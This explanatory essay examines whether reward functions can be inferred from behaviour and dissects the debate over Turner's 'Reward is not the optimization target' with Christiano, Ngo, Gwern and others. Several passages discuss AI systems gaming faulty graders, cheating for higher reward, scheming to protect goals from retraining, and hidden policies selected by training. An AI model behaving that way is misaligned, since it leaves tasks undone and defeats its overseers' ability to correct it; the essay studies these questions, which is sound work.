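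A perfect agent's choices show which action is best, but not by how much. If action A gives a reward of 1 and action B gives 0, a perfect agent always chooses A, and it would still do so if B gave 0.9. A fallible agent's choices can reveal more. In one standard model, the Boltzmann model, an agent chooses each action with a probability proportional to e raised to the action's value, so it errs more often when it loses less by erring. In a single choice between A and B, this agent would choose A with probability 73% if B gave 0, but only 52% if B gave 0.9.

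Skalse and colleagues prove that, in a fixed environment, the behaviour of such an agent identifies the reward function except for two kinds of change. One is potential-based shaping. The other moves reward between an action's possible outcomes without changing the average. For example, if an action leads to heads or tails with equal probability, a reward of 1 for either result produces the same behaviour as a reward of 2 for heads and 0 for tails.

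Other data can distinguish reward functions that predict the same behaviour. On the chain, R and R′ give equal returns for every complete run from s₀, so a full list of those returns would not tell them apart. But suppose a judge compares parts of runs, and errs in the same way as the Boltzmann agent. The step from s₀ to s₁ is worth 0 under R and 0.45 under R′, so the judge would prefer it to no step at all 50% of the time under R and 61% under R′. Skalse and colleagues show that unlimited comparisons of this sort determine the reward for every step that can occur.

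This ambiguity does no harm as long as all the remaining candidates lead to the same behaviour, but they may not when the environment changes. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe an agent on a grid with a slippery floor. When it tries to go right, it lands directly to the right, up and to the right, or down and to the right, with equal probability, and it slips similarly in the other directions. With numbers chosen to fit their description, one reward function gives 1 for each of these three rightward moves. Another gives 2 for each diagonal move and −1 for the straight one. Both reverse the signs for moves to the left and give 0 for moves straight up or down. Trying to go right is worth 1 on average under either function, so they produce the same behaviour on the slippery floor. Once the floor dries and the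 agent lands where it aims, going right is worth 1 under the first function and −1 under the second, so the agent would go right under the first and left under the second.

Skalse and Abate prove that such reversals are possible after any change, however small, in how actions lead to outcomes. A change in the discount factor can have the same effect wherever actions affect outcomes. These are worst-case results, and a reward function that penalises straight moves and rewards diagonal ones seems a strange one for anybody to have. Skalse and Abate add that an observer who favours simple reward functions will probably infer one close to the true one, if the true one is likely to be simple and certain technical conditions hold. This is a reasonable way to choose between candidates, but it affects only the prior odds, because the likelihood ratio between the two grid functions stays at 1 until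 the floor dries.

Knowing the reward function would not be enough either, because the agent's beliefs may be ambiguous. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, Google DeepMind, 2025) assumes that an agent maximizes a known quantity and correctly predicts the effects of its actions in training. In the paper's example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments for patients whose blood pressure also affects their recovery. The paper gives two causal models that agree on every statistic from training. The AI then encounters patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure.

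For these patients, one causal model implies that treatment 1 works 80% of the time and treatment 0 works 20%. The other implies 40% for treatment 1 and 80% for treatment 0. An observer who knows everything the AI did in training still can't predict which treatment it will now choose. But if the new condition was common in training, the observer can sometimes rule out particular choices.

These theorems describe ideal observers, and real observers may be able to infer less. *Behavioral Inference at Scale* (2025) tested whether classifiers could identify the profiles of language-model agents from over 1.5 million sequences of behaviour. Each of the 36 profiles combined a motivation with a "belief system" such as Lawful Neutral or Chaotic Evil, labels familiar from fantasy role-playing games. The best classifiers identified the motivation 98–100% of the time but the belief system only 34% of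 the time. This doesn't prove that behaviour lacks the information needed to identify the belief system. A better classifier might find it in the same sequences, and the same classifier might find it in situations where Lawful Neutral and Chaotic Evil characters act differently.

### When the two tests disagree

Barring the contested word and comparing predictions often give the same verdict, as they do for the squirrel, but their verdicts can differ even over a plain matter of fact. Chalmers mentions a dispute about whether the number of odd digits among the first 10¹⁰⁰ digits of π is odd or even. The parties mean the same thing by every word, and one of them is right, but no computer could work through that many digits. Chalmers calls the dispute pointless but not verbal.

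The tests also give different results for disagreements about values, as they did for moral responsibility. Two people may agree there is a 68% chance that a model follows its grader, and agree about everything it would do in either case, but disagree about whether a company may release it at that level of risk. More data about the model could change the 68%, but would not settle how much risk is acceptable.

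Examining a system's internals can settle some disputes about a hidden mechanism, but perhaps not all. Wiewiora's two learners behave identically, but anyone with access to the program can tell them apart. Bellot and colleagues prove that behaviour in training can never show that an agent regards its own decision as unfair. They count a decision as fair to a person if that person would have done equally well as a member of another group. Nobody observes the same person in both groups, so any record of behaviour is compatible with the agent regarding its decision as fair. Their theorem leaves open whether researchers could find the answer by studying the network's internals. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* raises a more radical possibility, that several attributions of beliefs may predict the same behaviour in every situation we care about, with no fact about which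 one the system really has. In that case, studying the internals would not settle the question either.

Two people can also predict different things when their dispute is only verbal. Guido, who thought that the English word "billion" means 10¹², would bet against finding "seven billion people" in an American almanac, and Fozzy would bet on it. The almanac would settle the bet only by showing how Americans use the word. The prediction test must therefore count only observations of the thing in dispute, not of what people call it.

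### Using both tests

The two tests combine into a short procedure. Suppose two engineers, Ana and Ben, disagree about whether a coding model "wants" a high score.

1. **Locate the word.** Here it is "wants".
2. **Restate both positions without it.** Ana says that the model submits whatever will score highest, even when it can tell that this leaves the task undone. Ben says that the model has no feelings about its score. Both claims could be true, and if Ana and Ben accept both, their dispute was verbal. Suppose, however, that Ben also thinks the model would submit the correct program.
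3. **List the observations that would count.** The restated claims give different probabilities to what the model submits when the tests have a bug and the model has noticed it. Ana and Ben should write these probabilities down before they look.
4. **Ask who can make the observations.** Anyone who can use the model can give it a faulty test suite. Changing what it believes about its grader through further training, as Højmark and colleagues did, takes access to the model itself, which often only the company that built it has.
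5. **Ask whether any decision depends on the answer.** If Ana and Ben only have to decide whether to repair the faulty tests, they should repair them whoever is right. If they have to decide whether to let the model work where nobody will check its programs, they need to know.

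## What is left of "reward is not the optimization target" when the contested words are removed?

The best-known dispute about reward and AI goals concerns an essay whose title contains three ambiguous words. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher with a doctorate in reinforcement learning theory, wrote *Reward is not the optimization target* in 2022 to challenge an assumption he had once shared, that a sufficiently smart system trained on reward will pursue reward. The essay drew 89 comments, including several from other well-known researchers, who disagreed about whether Turner was right and whether many people had ever held the assumption.

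### The essay in its own terms

Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward. For example, a person who chooses this way would rather have the reward of eating pizza without the pizza than the pizza without the reward. An agent can meet this definition without representing reward internally. Turner argues that reinforcement learning does not generally produce such agents.

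In his main example, you go out for pizza with friends after work. The first bite releases reward in your brain, which then identifies the recent thoughts and decisions that led to it and makes them more likely in similar situations, a process called credit assignment. You had been thinking that it would be fun to see your friends, that the pizza shop was nearby and that it was time to take out your wallet. Credit assignment strengthens these thoughts, none of which was about reward. If you had instead gone because you expected pizza to activate your reward circuitry, credit assignment would have strengthened that thought, and you would have become a little more like a reward optimizer.

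In another example, a person trains an AI to put away trash by pressing a button whenever it succeeds. Turner replaces "reward" with "cognition-updater" because he thinks reward updates the network's cognition. If the AI learns how the button works and considers pressing it, it can foresee that doing so would train it to press the button more often. Turner asks why the AI would want that, when training has so far strengthened only its thoughts about trash.

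He accepts that some training algorithms provably find the policy with the highest return, but only under conditions such as trying every action. A brain that worked like that, he writes, could force you to cross the world for cocaine if cocaine was rewarding enough. People escape this because they don't try everything, and an AI that tried every action in the real world would soon destroy itself.

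Turner has since narrowed the essay. An early version said that agents which don't think about reward before getting it will not become reward optimizers, because there are no such thoughts for reward to strengthen. He changed this to say that the most direct route to becoming a reward optimizer seems to be already acting for the sake of reward. In November 2022 he withdrew the statement that reward strengthens whatever computations came before it, which he no longer thought was true in general. In a September 2023 note, he restricted the whole essay to model-free policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE, which adjust the policy directly without learning to predict how the environment will respond.

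### A better name for reward

Turner was playing Yudkowsky's Taboo when he replaced "reward" with "cognition-updater". The new name lacks the pleasant associations that might lead someone to assume that a network will like reward, but it has associations of its own. It describes what the number does to one network at one moment, so a reader naturally pictures an agent deciding whether to let something alter its mind. If we instead call the number "the quantity that training has been pushing up all along", the same reader may expect the AI to press the button.

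Both names are accurate, and changing the name can't affect what the AI will do. Turner's question about the button shows that a pleasant-sounding word gives us no reason to expect the AI to press the button or not to press it.

In *Think carefully before calling RL policies agents*, Turner proposes plainer terms: "reinforcement" for "reward" and "reinforcement-maximizing policy" for "optimal policy". These are an improvement, though "reinforcement" suggests that rewarded outputs become more likely, which is not always true under GRPO.

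A more neutral label is "training number", the number that the training algorithm uses to calculate changes to the parameters. This label leaves open whether the network knows or cares about the number.

### Three claims under one title

In a follow-up published in December 2025, Turner said that his essay had made three claims. He had set out two of them explicitly in 2022. The remaining one, about definitions, he had made throughout without listing it. Here are all three, with restatements that avoid "reward", "optimize", "target" and "objective":

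| Turner's claim | Restatement |
|---|---|
| Reward is not by definition the optimization target. | From the fact that someone trained a network by reinforcement learning, it does not follow that the network chooses its actions in order to raise the training number. |
| In realistic settings, reward functions do not represent goals. | The rule that assigns training numbers is not a ranking of outcomes from worse to better. It determines which behaviour becomes more likely. |
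| Trained systems will not primarily optimize the reward signal. | If a trained network can either do the task for a low training number or leave it undone for a high one, it will usually do the task. |

The title covers all of these, but someone can accept the claim about definitions and reject the prediction about behaviour. Steve Byrnes, another safety researcher, said in the comments that he would have added "necessarily" to Turner's statement that the agent won't try to maximize reward. That addition would change the statement from the prediction to the claim about definitions.

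Olli Järviniemi reviewed the essay very favourably but later worried that the review had blurred the same distinction. Järviniemi still thought it worth saying that it isn't true by definition that models pursue reward, but also thought that future models might well pursue it.

### Does it follow from the definition?

The one-parameter policy that learned to choose A over B is enough to prove Turner's claim about definitions. Reinforcement learning trained it, but it has no inputs and stores only one value, so it cannot be choosing A because of a result it expects. The proof is sound but shows very little, since it would hold even if every large language model turned out to be a reward optimizer.

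People can still seem to deny the claim, because "reinforcement learning maximizes reward" has a true reading. It can mean that the training algorithm changes the parameters in directions that raise the average training number, which is roughly what REINFORCE does. Richard Ngo, who had earlier made a point similar to Turner's, dislikes Turner's title because it implies that there is only one target. He suggests distinguishing the algorithm's optimization target from the policy's, and he avoids "the agent's target" because "agent" could mean either. This is Chalmers's subscript gambit, and it works here.

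Turner and Ngo both appeal to evolution. Natural selection favoured genes that spread, yet few people spend their lives trying to spread their genes. Turner concludes that selecting for something need not produce creatures that pursue it. Ngo points out that biologists can say evolution optimizes for genetic fitness without being wrong about what people pursue. These points are compatible, and both are right.

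Turner's charge that the field believes the false version rests partly on quotations, and one of them led to a dispute of the same kind. A survey article says that animals learn to achieve goals, and gives optimizing the expected sum of future rewards as an example. Turner took this as evidence of the mistake. Daniel Filan replied that "rewards" in that article are things the animal values, such as food and mating. On that reading, the sentence says that animals trade such things off against each other fairly consistently, which is plausible. Turner thought that later passages in the article used "reward" for a signal in the brain. They disagreed about how to read the article, so no experiment on animals would have helped.

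How many researchers have made the mistake is a question of fact that remains whatever vocabulary is used. Ngo thinks fewer have made it than Turner supposes. Evan Hubinger thinks most serious alignment researchers understand the point. He co-wrote *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), an early warning that a trained model may pursue something other than what its training rewarded. Turner answered that he had to explain the point every week, and that a senior researcher had made the mistake when asked privately what a certain training scenario would produce, and had acknowledged it. Another commenter also explained it often, and thought people understood the point but had not applied it to the rest of their reasoning about alignment.

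Turner had also pointed to *Reward is Enough*, a paper by some of the field's most famous researchers. He thought that it plainly contained the error and that nobody in the field had objected. Ngo quoted the summary's claim that maximizing reward is enough to produce intelligent behaviour, which could be true whatever the resulting system pursues. Turner conceded that he had misread part of the paper, though he still thought that *Reward is Enough* missed his point. Ngo also predicted that reinforcement learning researchers would mostly give sensible answers if asked about the two targets separately. A survey could test this, and would be better evidence than either man's recollections.

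### Turner and Bengio

It can be hard to tell which claim someone is making. In a later comment on *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner describes a talk Yoshua Bengio gave at an alignment workshop. Turner understood Bengio to be saying that reinforcement learning trains systems that maximize reward, and challenged him during questions. Bengio was incredulous that Turner disagreed. They talked afterwards, and Turner sent him the essay, but Bengio disagreed with that too. This worried Turner because Bengio has a good deal of influence on AI policy.

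A reader called "Lauren (often wrong)" suspected that Bengio and Turner had misunderstood each other. On this view, Bengio meant that training searches for a policy that gets as much reward as possible, while Turner meant that the resulting policy need not pursue reward. Each could accept what the other meant, so the dispute would be about words.

Turner replied that he was pretty sure Bengio was talking about trained policies, and meant that by default they would keep maximizing reward in situations unlike those in their training. As evidence, he said that Bengio's next slide cited *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward*, which Turner reads as a strong version of this view. He added that Bengio later appeared to clarify or back down, in a way that seemed inconsistent with the slides, and that he was confused about what Bengio thought.

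The slide is fairly good evidence for Turner's interpretation. Someone who only wanted to describe what the training algorithm increases would hardly need a paper about agents that interfere with their own reward. If Turner is right, he and Bengio expect different behaviour from trained systems, so their dispute is substantive.

Bengio's reason for expecting it would still matter. The one-parameter policy refutes him if his reason is that maximizing reward is what reinforcement learning does, but not if he has an argument specific to very capable systems. In December 2025 Turner still described Bengio as treating the view as true by definition, though this is only Turner's account. They could have made faster progress at the workshop if each had tried to state his view without the word "reward".

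### Does a reward function represent a goal?

Turner thinks a reward function is better understood as a schedule that determines which computations training will strengthen. Turner contrasts this with a utility function, which expresses how good each outcome is compared with others. The two can look the same when written down because both assign numbers to outcomes.

"Represent" and "goal" are nearly as ambiguous as the words already removed, so it helps to specify whose ranking of outcomes is meant. If it is the network's, Turner is right that the rule for assigning training numbers need not match it. For example, the agent that followed its partner through the wrong sequence of spheres was trained with a correct rule. None of the critics quoted here disputes that the rule and the network's ranking can differ.

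If the ranking is the developers', whether the reward rule records it depends on the developers. Turner thinks most practitioners do see the rule as recording how good each outcome is, with reward shaping as the main exception. An engineer who gives a learner 0.45 for one step towards a goal usually doesn't care about the step itself. We can't infer what the network will do from whether the rule records what its developers want.

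In one theoretical case, the rule also describes what the agent pursues. AIXI, an idealized agent that is impossible to run on a real computer, is defined as taking whichever action has the highest expected reward. Hubinger pointed out that one could build a reward maximizer directly with something like AIXI. Turner agrees but doubts that anyone will build advanced AI this way, so he limits his claim to realistic settings.

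The remaining disagreement is mostly about the word "objective". *Risks from Learned Optimization* calls the reward function the "base objective", and Turner objected that reward is not a kind of objective. Chris van Merwijk, another of the paper's co-authors, responded with something very close to the method of elimination. Van Merwijk asked Turner to compare two statements:

- A reward function is an objective function, but it affects behaviour only by reinforcing computations that the model already performs, and it does not encode the model's goal.
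- A reward function is not an objective function, and it affects behaviour only by reinforcing computations that the model already performs, and it does not encode the model's goal.

Van Merwijk asked whether there was any difference between them. Turner said that calling reward an objective was like calling a blue cake red. Van Merwijk replied that the usage fitted van Merwijk's own definition of "objective", so Turner's denial was about terminology, "not a claim about math/the world".

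By Chalmers's test, van Merwijk is right. Without the word "objective", both of them say the same thing about what the training number does to the network, and neither made another claim about the mechanism that the other disputed.

Turner could accept this and still object to the word "objective". He told Hubinger that how researchers frame the problem in their day-to-day reasoning really matters, and suggested calling the base objective a "cognitive-update-generator". Their dispute is then a metalinguistic negotiation, like the cooks' dispute over "spicy", and the relevant evidence is whether the word "objective" leads people into error.

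Some of the evidence favours Turner. Van Merwijk admitted that the term does not convey the point, and found that many readers of the 2019 paper missed it. But van Merwijk also noticed that people kept making the mistake after Turner explained the point to them in his own terms, so the idea seems hard to get across under either name.

As part of the same claim, Turner advised researchers to stop looking for an objective that would be safe to maximize and to ask instead how to grow good cognition inside the network. Ngo thought this was an overcorrection. He said that improving the reward function step by step is a very good way to influence how a network thinks, and that developers have few others.

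Turner answered that he had relatively little idea which changes to a reward function would improve the network's thinking. Ngo replied that nobody needs a complete theory to expect that rewarding an AI for lying will make it less honest. Turner agreed, but he was less sure about more elaborate methods, such as amplification, in which AI systems help people judge what another AI has done. He said these might well help, but asked how we would know. Ngo thought they could at least help people catch more lies.

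Very little of this exchange depends on the word "objective". Ngo and Turner could ask whether training a model with graders that catch more of its lies makes it lie less when nobody is checking. Developers could test this by training two copies of a model with different graders. Ngo seems more confident of the answer than Turner, so there is a factual question behind the advice to think about cognition first.

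### Will a trained system leave the task undone?

The prediction about behaviour loses the least when the vocabulary changes, because it is about what a network will do when the task and the training number require different actions. The word "usually", which replaces Turner's "reliably" and "primarily", is still somewhat vague, but Turner quantified it in his formal predictions of December 2025.

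Turner also states the prediction in terms of motives, which makes it a different claim: agents will not come to "intrinsically and primarily value" their reward signal. A schemer might leave a task undone to get a high training score because it wants to protect some further goal from being trained away. If it did so reliably, it would count as a reward optimizer under Turner's definition without valuing reward for its own sake. A system can also value reward to some extent without being a reward optimizer, and Turner expects generally intelligent agents to have weaker, secondary values around reward.

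The pizza example is of limited help here because it is about pleasure, which may not be the reward. In a footnote, Turner says that most people, unless they were really hungry, would prefer the pleasure of pizza without the pizza to the pizza without the pleasure. If pleasure is the reward, then most people are reward optimizers, at least about pizza. But Turner doesn't think pleasure is the same as the signal the brain learns from, although he says he doesn't know how the two are related. People probably would choose the pleasure over the pizza, but it is much harder to say whether they would choose the learning signal over the pizza if the signal came without any pleasure.

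The most important objection to the prediction comes from Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback. He thinks that once a system has a sophisticated understanding of the world, choosing the actions it expects to lead to reward will tend to outperform trying to complete the task. He therefore expects training to favour choosing actions for their expected reward over time.

The objection is just as clear without the contested words. Suppose a grader mistakenly gives a high number, on 2% of tasks, only to an answer that leaves the task undone. A network that always does the task gets the high number on 980 of 1,000 tasks. Another network always predicts the grader correctly and submits what the grader will approve, so it gets the high number on all 1,000. This is a reason to expect training that raises the number to favour the network that predicts the grader.

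If the grader never made a mistake, both networks would score 1,000 and this reason would disappear. Turner relies on such ties when he argues that selecting for reward equally selects for whatever always accompanies it. For example, if an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, selecting for reward also selects for reaching red objects. Christiano replied that reward and the intended task don't always go together in practice, unless developers take extraordinary care with their reward signals. He seems right, since graders do make mistakes.

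But training will not necessarily find a policy just because it scores higher. Byrnes pointed out that other features of training can favour a policy that scores slightly lower. One is regularization, which penalizes some parameter settings regardless of their score. Turner also thinks that the selection argument leaves out how each update works, and that a capable agent might steer its own training. He describes an agent that training has so far reinforced for getting raspberries, each worth a reward of 1. It can now go through a maze to reach a blueberry worth 100. If the agent cares about raspberries and can foresee that eating the blueberry would turn it into an agent that seeks blueberries, it will stay out of the maze, so training will never reinforce eating the blueberry.

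Jacob Cannell found this combination of abilities bizarre. If an agent can predict how a large reward would change it, it can presumably predict the reward too, and Cannell thought any sensible agent like this would go for the blueberry unless something else stopped it. He offered to bet that EfficientZero, a program that learns a model of its surroundings and uses it to plan, would go for it. Turner answered that people learned to avoid vices long before they knew about the brain's reward circuitry, because they noticed that indulging in a vice once made them more likely to do it again. He was not sure how often an AI would do the same.

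Cannell and Turner disagree about what such an agent will do in a maze, and they would still disagree if they stopped using the word "reward". EfficientZero's choice would be informative but would not settle the disagreement, because Turner's argument assumes an agent that can foresee how training would change it. If EfficientZero ate the blueberry, he could reasonably say that it lacked that foresight. For the experiment to be a fair test, they would first have to agree on how to tell whether an agent has this ability.

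### What Turner has withdrawn

In December 2025 Turner withdrew one of his arguments for the prediction. He had reasoned that training strengthens the computations that lead to reward, and that pursuing reward would probably have to take hold early to become a system's main goal. But early in training the system would not yet know what reward was, and by the time it found out, it would already care about other things, much as children care about their friends long before they learn anything about the brain.

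This may be true of a network that starts from random parameters, but a language model has learned about reward before its reinforcement learning begins. Turner says he did not yet understand language models deeply in 2022 and was used to thinking about robots that people train by pressing a button. He now accepts that a language model could be thinking about reward when this training starts, and that the training could strengthen those thoughts.

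The same change weakens another passage in the essay. Turner imagined someone asking why an AI in training would not think, from the start, that putting trash away leads to reward. He replied by asking why an AI working in a blue room would not think that putting trash away leads to the wall being blue. Neither thought is a likely starting point for a new network, but a language model is much more likely to start with the one about reward, because its training text contains many discussions of AI systems that pursue reward and presumably very few of AI systems that pursue blue walls.

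Turner now considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022. One reason is that models already have the concept. He also thinks a model might have picked up the stereotype that smart AIs always want reward, and might act accordingly once it thinks of itself as a smart AI. Finally, he thinks it would be easy to deliberately make a language model prioritize reward, perhaps just by telling it to.

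Turner's other arguments don't depend on when a system learns about reward. It could still be true that training favours whatever goes along with reward as much as it favours reward itself, or that a capable agent would protect the goals it already has. Turner still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not turn a model into a reward optimizer unless its developers instruct or train it to be one, and he has said in advance what kind of published result would prove him wrong.

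## Do "training selects for reward" and "reward reinforces habits" predict different things?

Christiano and Turner describe the same training in different terms. Christiano says that training selects whatever scores best, while Turner says that reward reinforces what the network already does, so its starting point matters. In one simple case, the two descriptions are mathematically identical.

### One equation with two names

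Take a policy that chooses among a few options. Each option i has its own parameter θ_i, and the policy chooses it with a probability p_i proportional to e^(θ_i). This rule is called a softmax. Natural policy gradient is a relative of REINFORCE that measures the size of a step by how much it changes the policy's probabilities, not its parameters. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, show that in this setting each θ_i simply rises at a rate equal to the option's reward, r_i. The probabilities then change at the rate

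dp_i/dt = p_i (r_i − r̄)

where r̄ is the average reward of the current policy.

Biologists call this the replicator equation. They use p_i for the share of a population that is of type i, and r_i for that type's fitness. Types fitter than average spread, and less fit types shrink. One can equally read the equation as a law of habit, in which a habit grows in proportion to how often the policy acts on it and how much better than usual the result is.

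Here is the equation at work on three options, where the average reward is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 + 0 × 10 = 0.55:

| Option | Probability | Reward | Reward minus average | Rate of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | −0.05 | −0.045 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.45 | +0.045 |
| 3 | 0 | 10 | 9.45 | 0 |

Option 3 is by far the best, but it never becomes more common because the policy never tries it. Both descriptions predict this, since selection can't spread a type with no members and reward can't strengthen an action that never happens. Turner gives the example of a wolf with a sniper rifle, which would be extremely fit, but no series of mutations leads to one.

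The equation also applies, in idealized form, to more practical algorithms. *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) gives a step-by-step version for tasks with many states, in which an action's expected return replaces its reward. *Wasserstein Flow Meets Replicator Dynamics* (2021) finds the same form in an idealized version of PPO, a popular algorithm for training language models, when the steps become very small.

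Someone who says training selected option 2 and someone who says training reinforced it therefore agree about every probability at every point in training. If they disagree about nothing else, their dispute is verbal. But people who prefer different descriptions often also expect different results from real training runs.

### Options the policy rarely tries

A softmax never gives an option a probability of exactly 0. Suppose option 3 starts with a probability of one in a million. Under the replicator equation, it catches up with option 1 after about 1.4 units of time, while option 2 needs about 4.4. Someone thinking in terms of selection might conclude that the best option will win from almost any starting point.

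But the equation averages over every possible attempt, and a real run makes only some of them. If option 3's probability stayed the same, the chance of trying it even once in 100,000 attempts would be about 10%. Ordinary policy gradient, which is closer to what engineers use, is also slower to reinforce rare options. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) points out that policy gradient multiplies the rate at which each θ_i changes by p_i. Option 3's θ would therefore change at only a millionth of its rate under the replicator equation.

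In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) measured how rare a behavior can be before reinforcement learning fails to reinforce it. They trained small language models from scratch on nine million text games. In these games a key usually opens a chest, though it sometimes jams. Occasionally the lock has changed, and only another tool, such as a hammer, will work. After the key fails twice, the other tool is more likely to work. The researchers controlled how often players in the games switched tools at this point, and then trained the models further with GRPO.

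When players switched in 1 of 23 such decisions, 9 of 10 runs with small groups learned to switch. When they switched in 1 of 232 or less often, none of 90 runs did. Training reduced the small probability the models gave to the hammer by between a quarter and a half, because it kept rewarding the key. But with four to eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs at the 1-in-232 level learned to switch.

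The best predictor of success was the number of groups in which the researchers expected at least one attempt to switch and win, which they could calculate before training. The chance of success was about 10% with 10 such groups, 50% with about 35, and 90% with 80. So training can overcome an exploration gap, but it doesn't always do so.

In 191 of 210 runs, the model learned to switch tools either for all nine kinds of obstacle tested (53 runs) or for none (138 runs). In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on one kind of obstacle, but its probability of switching there still rose by 93 percentage points. It had apparently learned a general habit of switching after failures. This matters for Turner's argument because a model that never thinks about reward on some task might start doing so after training has rewarded such thoughts on other tasks.

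These models had at most 85 million parameters and used a vocabulary of 108 words and symbols. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues also found that changes such as a lower learning rate could double or triple the number of groups a run needed. So the figure of 35 shouldn't be applied to a large model, though a similar count might be useful there.

### Do early habits last?

People who think of reward as reinforcing habits tend to expect early habits to last. Whether those habits last can depend on details of the training algorithm that neither description mentions.

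Suppose two options earn a reward of 1 and start with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, while a third earns 0 and starts at 0.6. Under the replicator equation, the ratio between the two rewarded options stays at 3 to 1, so when the unrewarded option has fallen to 1%, they are at 74% and 25%. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that under ordinary policy gradient this ratio grows, because the extra factor of p_i gives the more probable option larger updates. In this example, the rewarded options would be at about 95% and 4% when the unrewarded one reached 1%.

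Geodesic, a research group that studies how a model's starting point affects later training, used a 2026 toy model to examine what happens when the behavior that is more common early in training earns less reward. The policy can do a task honestly, which earns 0.8 on average because it can solve only 80% of the problems, or it can cheat, which always earns 1. If both behaviors start out equally likely, the policy learns to cheat. If cheating starts out rare enough, the policy first learns to do the task honestly, but with enough further training it switches to cheating.

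Barzdukas and colleagues prove that if training follows the exact gradient over a fixed set of options, every option that scores below the best eventually disappears. This supports Christiano's expectation. Under the replicator equation, a head start delays the disappearance surprisingly little. If honest work earns a reward of 0.8 and the alternative earns 1, a thousand-to-one lead for honest work lasts about 35 units of time, and a million-to-one lead lasts only twice as long.

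However, the proof gives no upper bound on how long the change takes under ordinary policy gradient, and developers have to stop training eventually. When Geodesic simulated training with a limited number of sampled attempts, runs from the same starting point often ended differently. From some starting points, training with the exact gradient led to honest work, but a fraction of the sampled runs led to cheating because the policy happened to cheat early on.

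Starting points matter most when two options earn the same reward. In another of Geodesic's toy models, an aligned and a misaligned pattern of thought produce the same behaviour in training but different behaviour elsewhere. Whichever starts out more common takes over, and we can't tell which one did from the model's behaviour in training. Even if training always reached the highest score, we still wouldn't know which of several equally good ways of reaching it the model had learned.

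Barzdukas and colleagues produced this effect in a language model with a billion parameters. They first trained it to answer multiple-choice questions as one of two characters. Alice answers questions labeled A correctly and refuses those labeled B, while Bob does the reverse. The model played each character about half the time. The researchers then used reinforcement learning only on questions labeled A, and the model came to play Alice almost every time. On the same set of questions, its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% with label A and fell from 40% to zero with label B.

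In a second experiment, the labels were years, and each character answered questions up to a certain year and refused later ones. Training on 2025 made the model answer questions from 2025, and training on 2026 made it answer those from 2026, but it kept refusing questions from 2027. The researchers had built these characters into the model, so the experiments show that training can select among hidden policies this way, but not that ordinary models contain such policies.

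### Evolution and the brain

Turner uses evolution to challenge the argument that selecting agents for reward will produce agents that optimize reward. If the argument were valid, he says, it would also prove that people optimize inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly how many copies of their genes they leave through their own offspring and those of their relatives.

A single counterexample from evolution could refute the claim that selection always produces agents that pursue what it selects for, but evolution is only weak evidence about how often selection does so. Christiano thinks that people have a fairly strong desire for fit grandchildren, and that further selection would make it stronger. On this view, evolution was moving towards creatures that pursue fitness but was still at an early stage.

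No early human had the concept of a gene, so evolution could not select for a desire to spread one's genes. That may be one reason people didn't evolve to pursue fitness, but it doesn't carry over to language models, which already have the concept of reward before reinforcement learning begins.

Turner's pizza example uses a separate analogy, to the reward signals in a person's brain. Christiano doubts that people are a good model here, because much besides reinforcement learning seems to shape what they want. He thinks their fear of death and their desire for their children to succeed fit poorly with the theory that all desires come from an internal reward. If he is right, the fact that people don't maximize reward tells us little about AI systems trained on reward.

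Byrnes, who thinks the brain runs something like a reinforcement learning (RL) algorithm, replied that he didn't know what it meant to call people not "purely" RL agents. An RL agent's program can also contain a world model that learns by prediction, and fixed parts that don't learn at all. He accepted that other things besides reward shape people's goals, but thinks reward has an outsized influence. The size of that influence is a factual question about the brain, but whether the brain counts as a "pure" RL agent depends mostly on what "pure" means.

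Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, draws the opposite lesson from evolution. Evolution cannot plan or model the world, but it produced people who do both, for example when they try to win at Go. So a training algorithm that doesn't search for reward might still produce a system that does.

### Systems that plan

Turner has limited the thesis of *Reward is not the optimization target* to model-free methods, which excludes model-based systems that predict the results of different actions and choose accordingly. Gwern argues that the thesis can still fail within this limit, because model-free training can produce a network that behaves like a model-based system.

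Gwern's example is a machine with two levers, only one of which gives a reward. A simple network with no inputs learns from REINFORCE to pull the left lever. If training then stops and the reward moves to the right lever, the network keeps pulling the left one forever. Suppose the same algorithm instead trains a network that has a memory and receives its past rewards as input, and the reward keeps moving during training. This network learns to detect when the reward has moved. If the reward moves after training has ended, the network pulls the wrong lever perhaps five times, gets nothing, and switches, even though its parameters no longer change.

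This is a real difference in behaviour, and researchers can test for it by changing the reward after training. Which behaviour a network shows depends on what it can observe, how varied its training was, and the algorithm. Many language models don't see their reward directly, but a coding agent that runs tests and reads the results sees something close to it.

Gwern and Turner also disagree about AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi. AlphaZero combines a neural network that estimates how good a position is with a search that looks ahead through possible moves. Turner denies that the combined system optimizes the reward signal. He thinks it might instead pursue something that coincided with reward in the past, such as winning or capturing pieces. He would agree with Gwern about a system that chose its actions mainly by searching on the reward itself, but he doesn't think AlphaZero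 does that.

Gwern replies that the search corrects the network's mistakes. If the network overvalues captures, a deep enough search will find the positions where capturing loses the game. With unlimited search, the program would look ahead to the end of every game, where the true reward is known, and the network's estimates would no longer matter. Gwern compares the network to a cache, a store of earlier results that saves the search from repeating work. These programs also give up pieces or territory when they are ahead if this makes victory more certain, because a narrow win earns the same reward as a large one.

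Turner suggested that he and Gwern might be using "reward as optimization target" differently, which may explain part of their disagreement. They could test the rest without using the phrase. Suppose engineers change the scoring inside AlphaZero's search so that losing earns the reward, without retraining the network. The network alone would still favour winning moves. A search that reached the end of every possible game would make the program play to lose. With an ordinary amount of search, the result would depend on how far ahead the program looks and how strongly the network guides the search. Gwern and Turner could each predict how much search the program would need before it started playing to lose.

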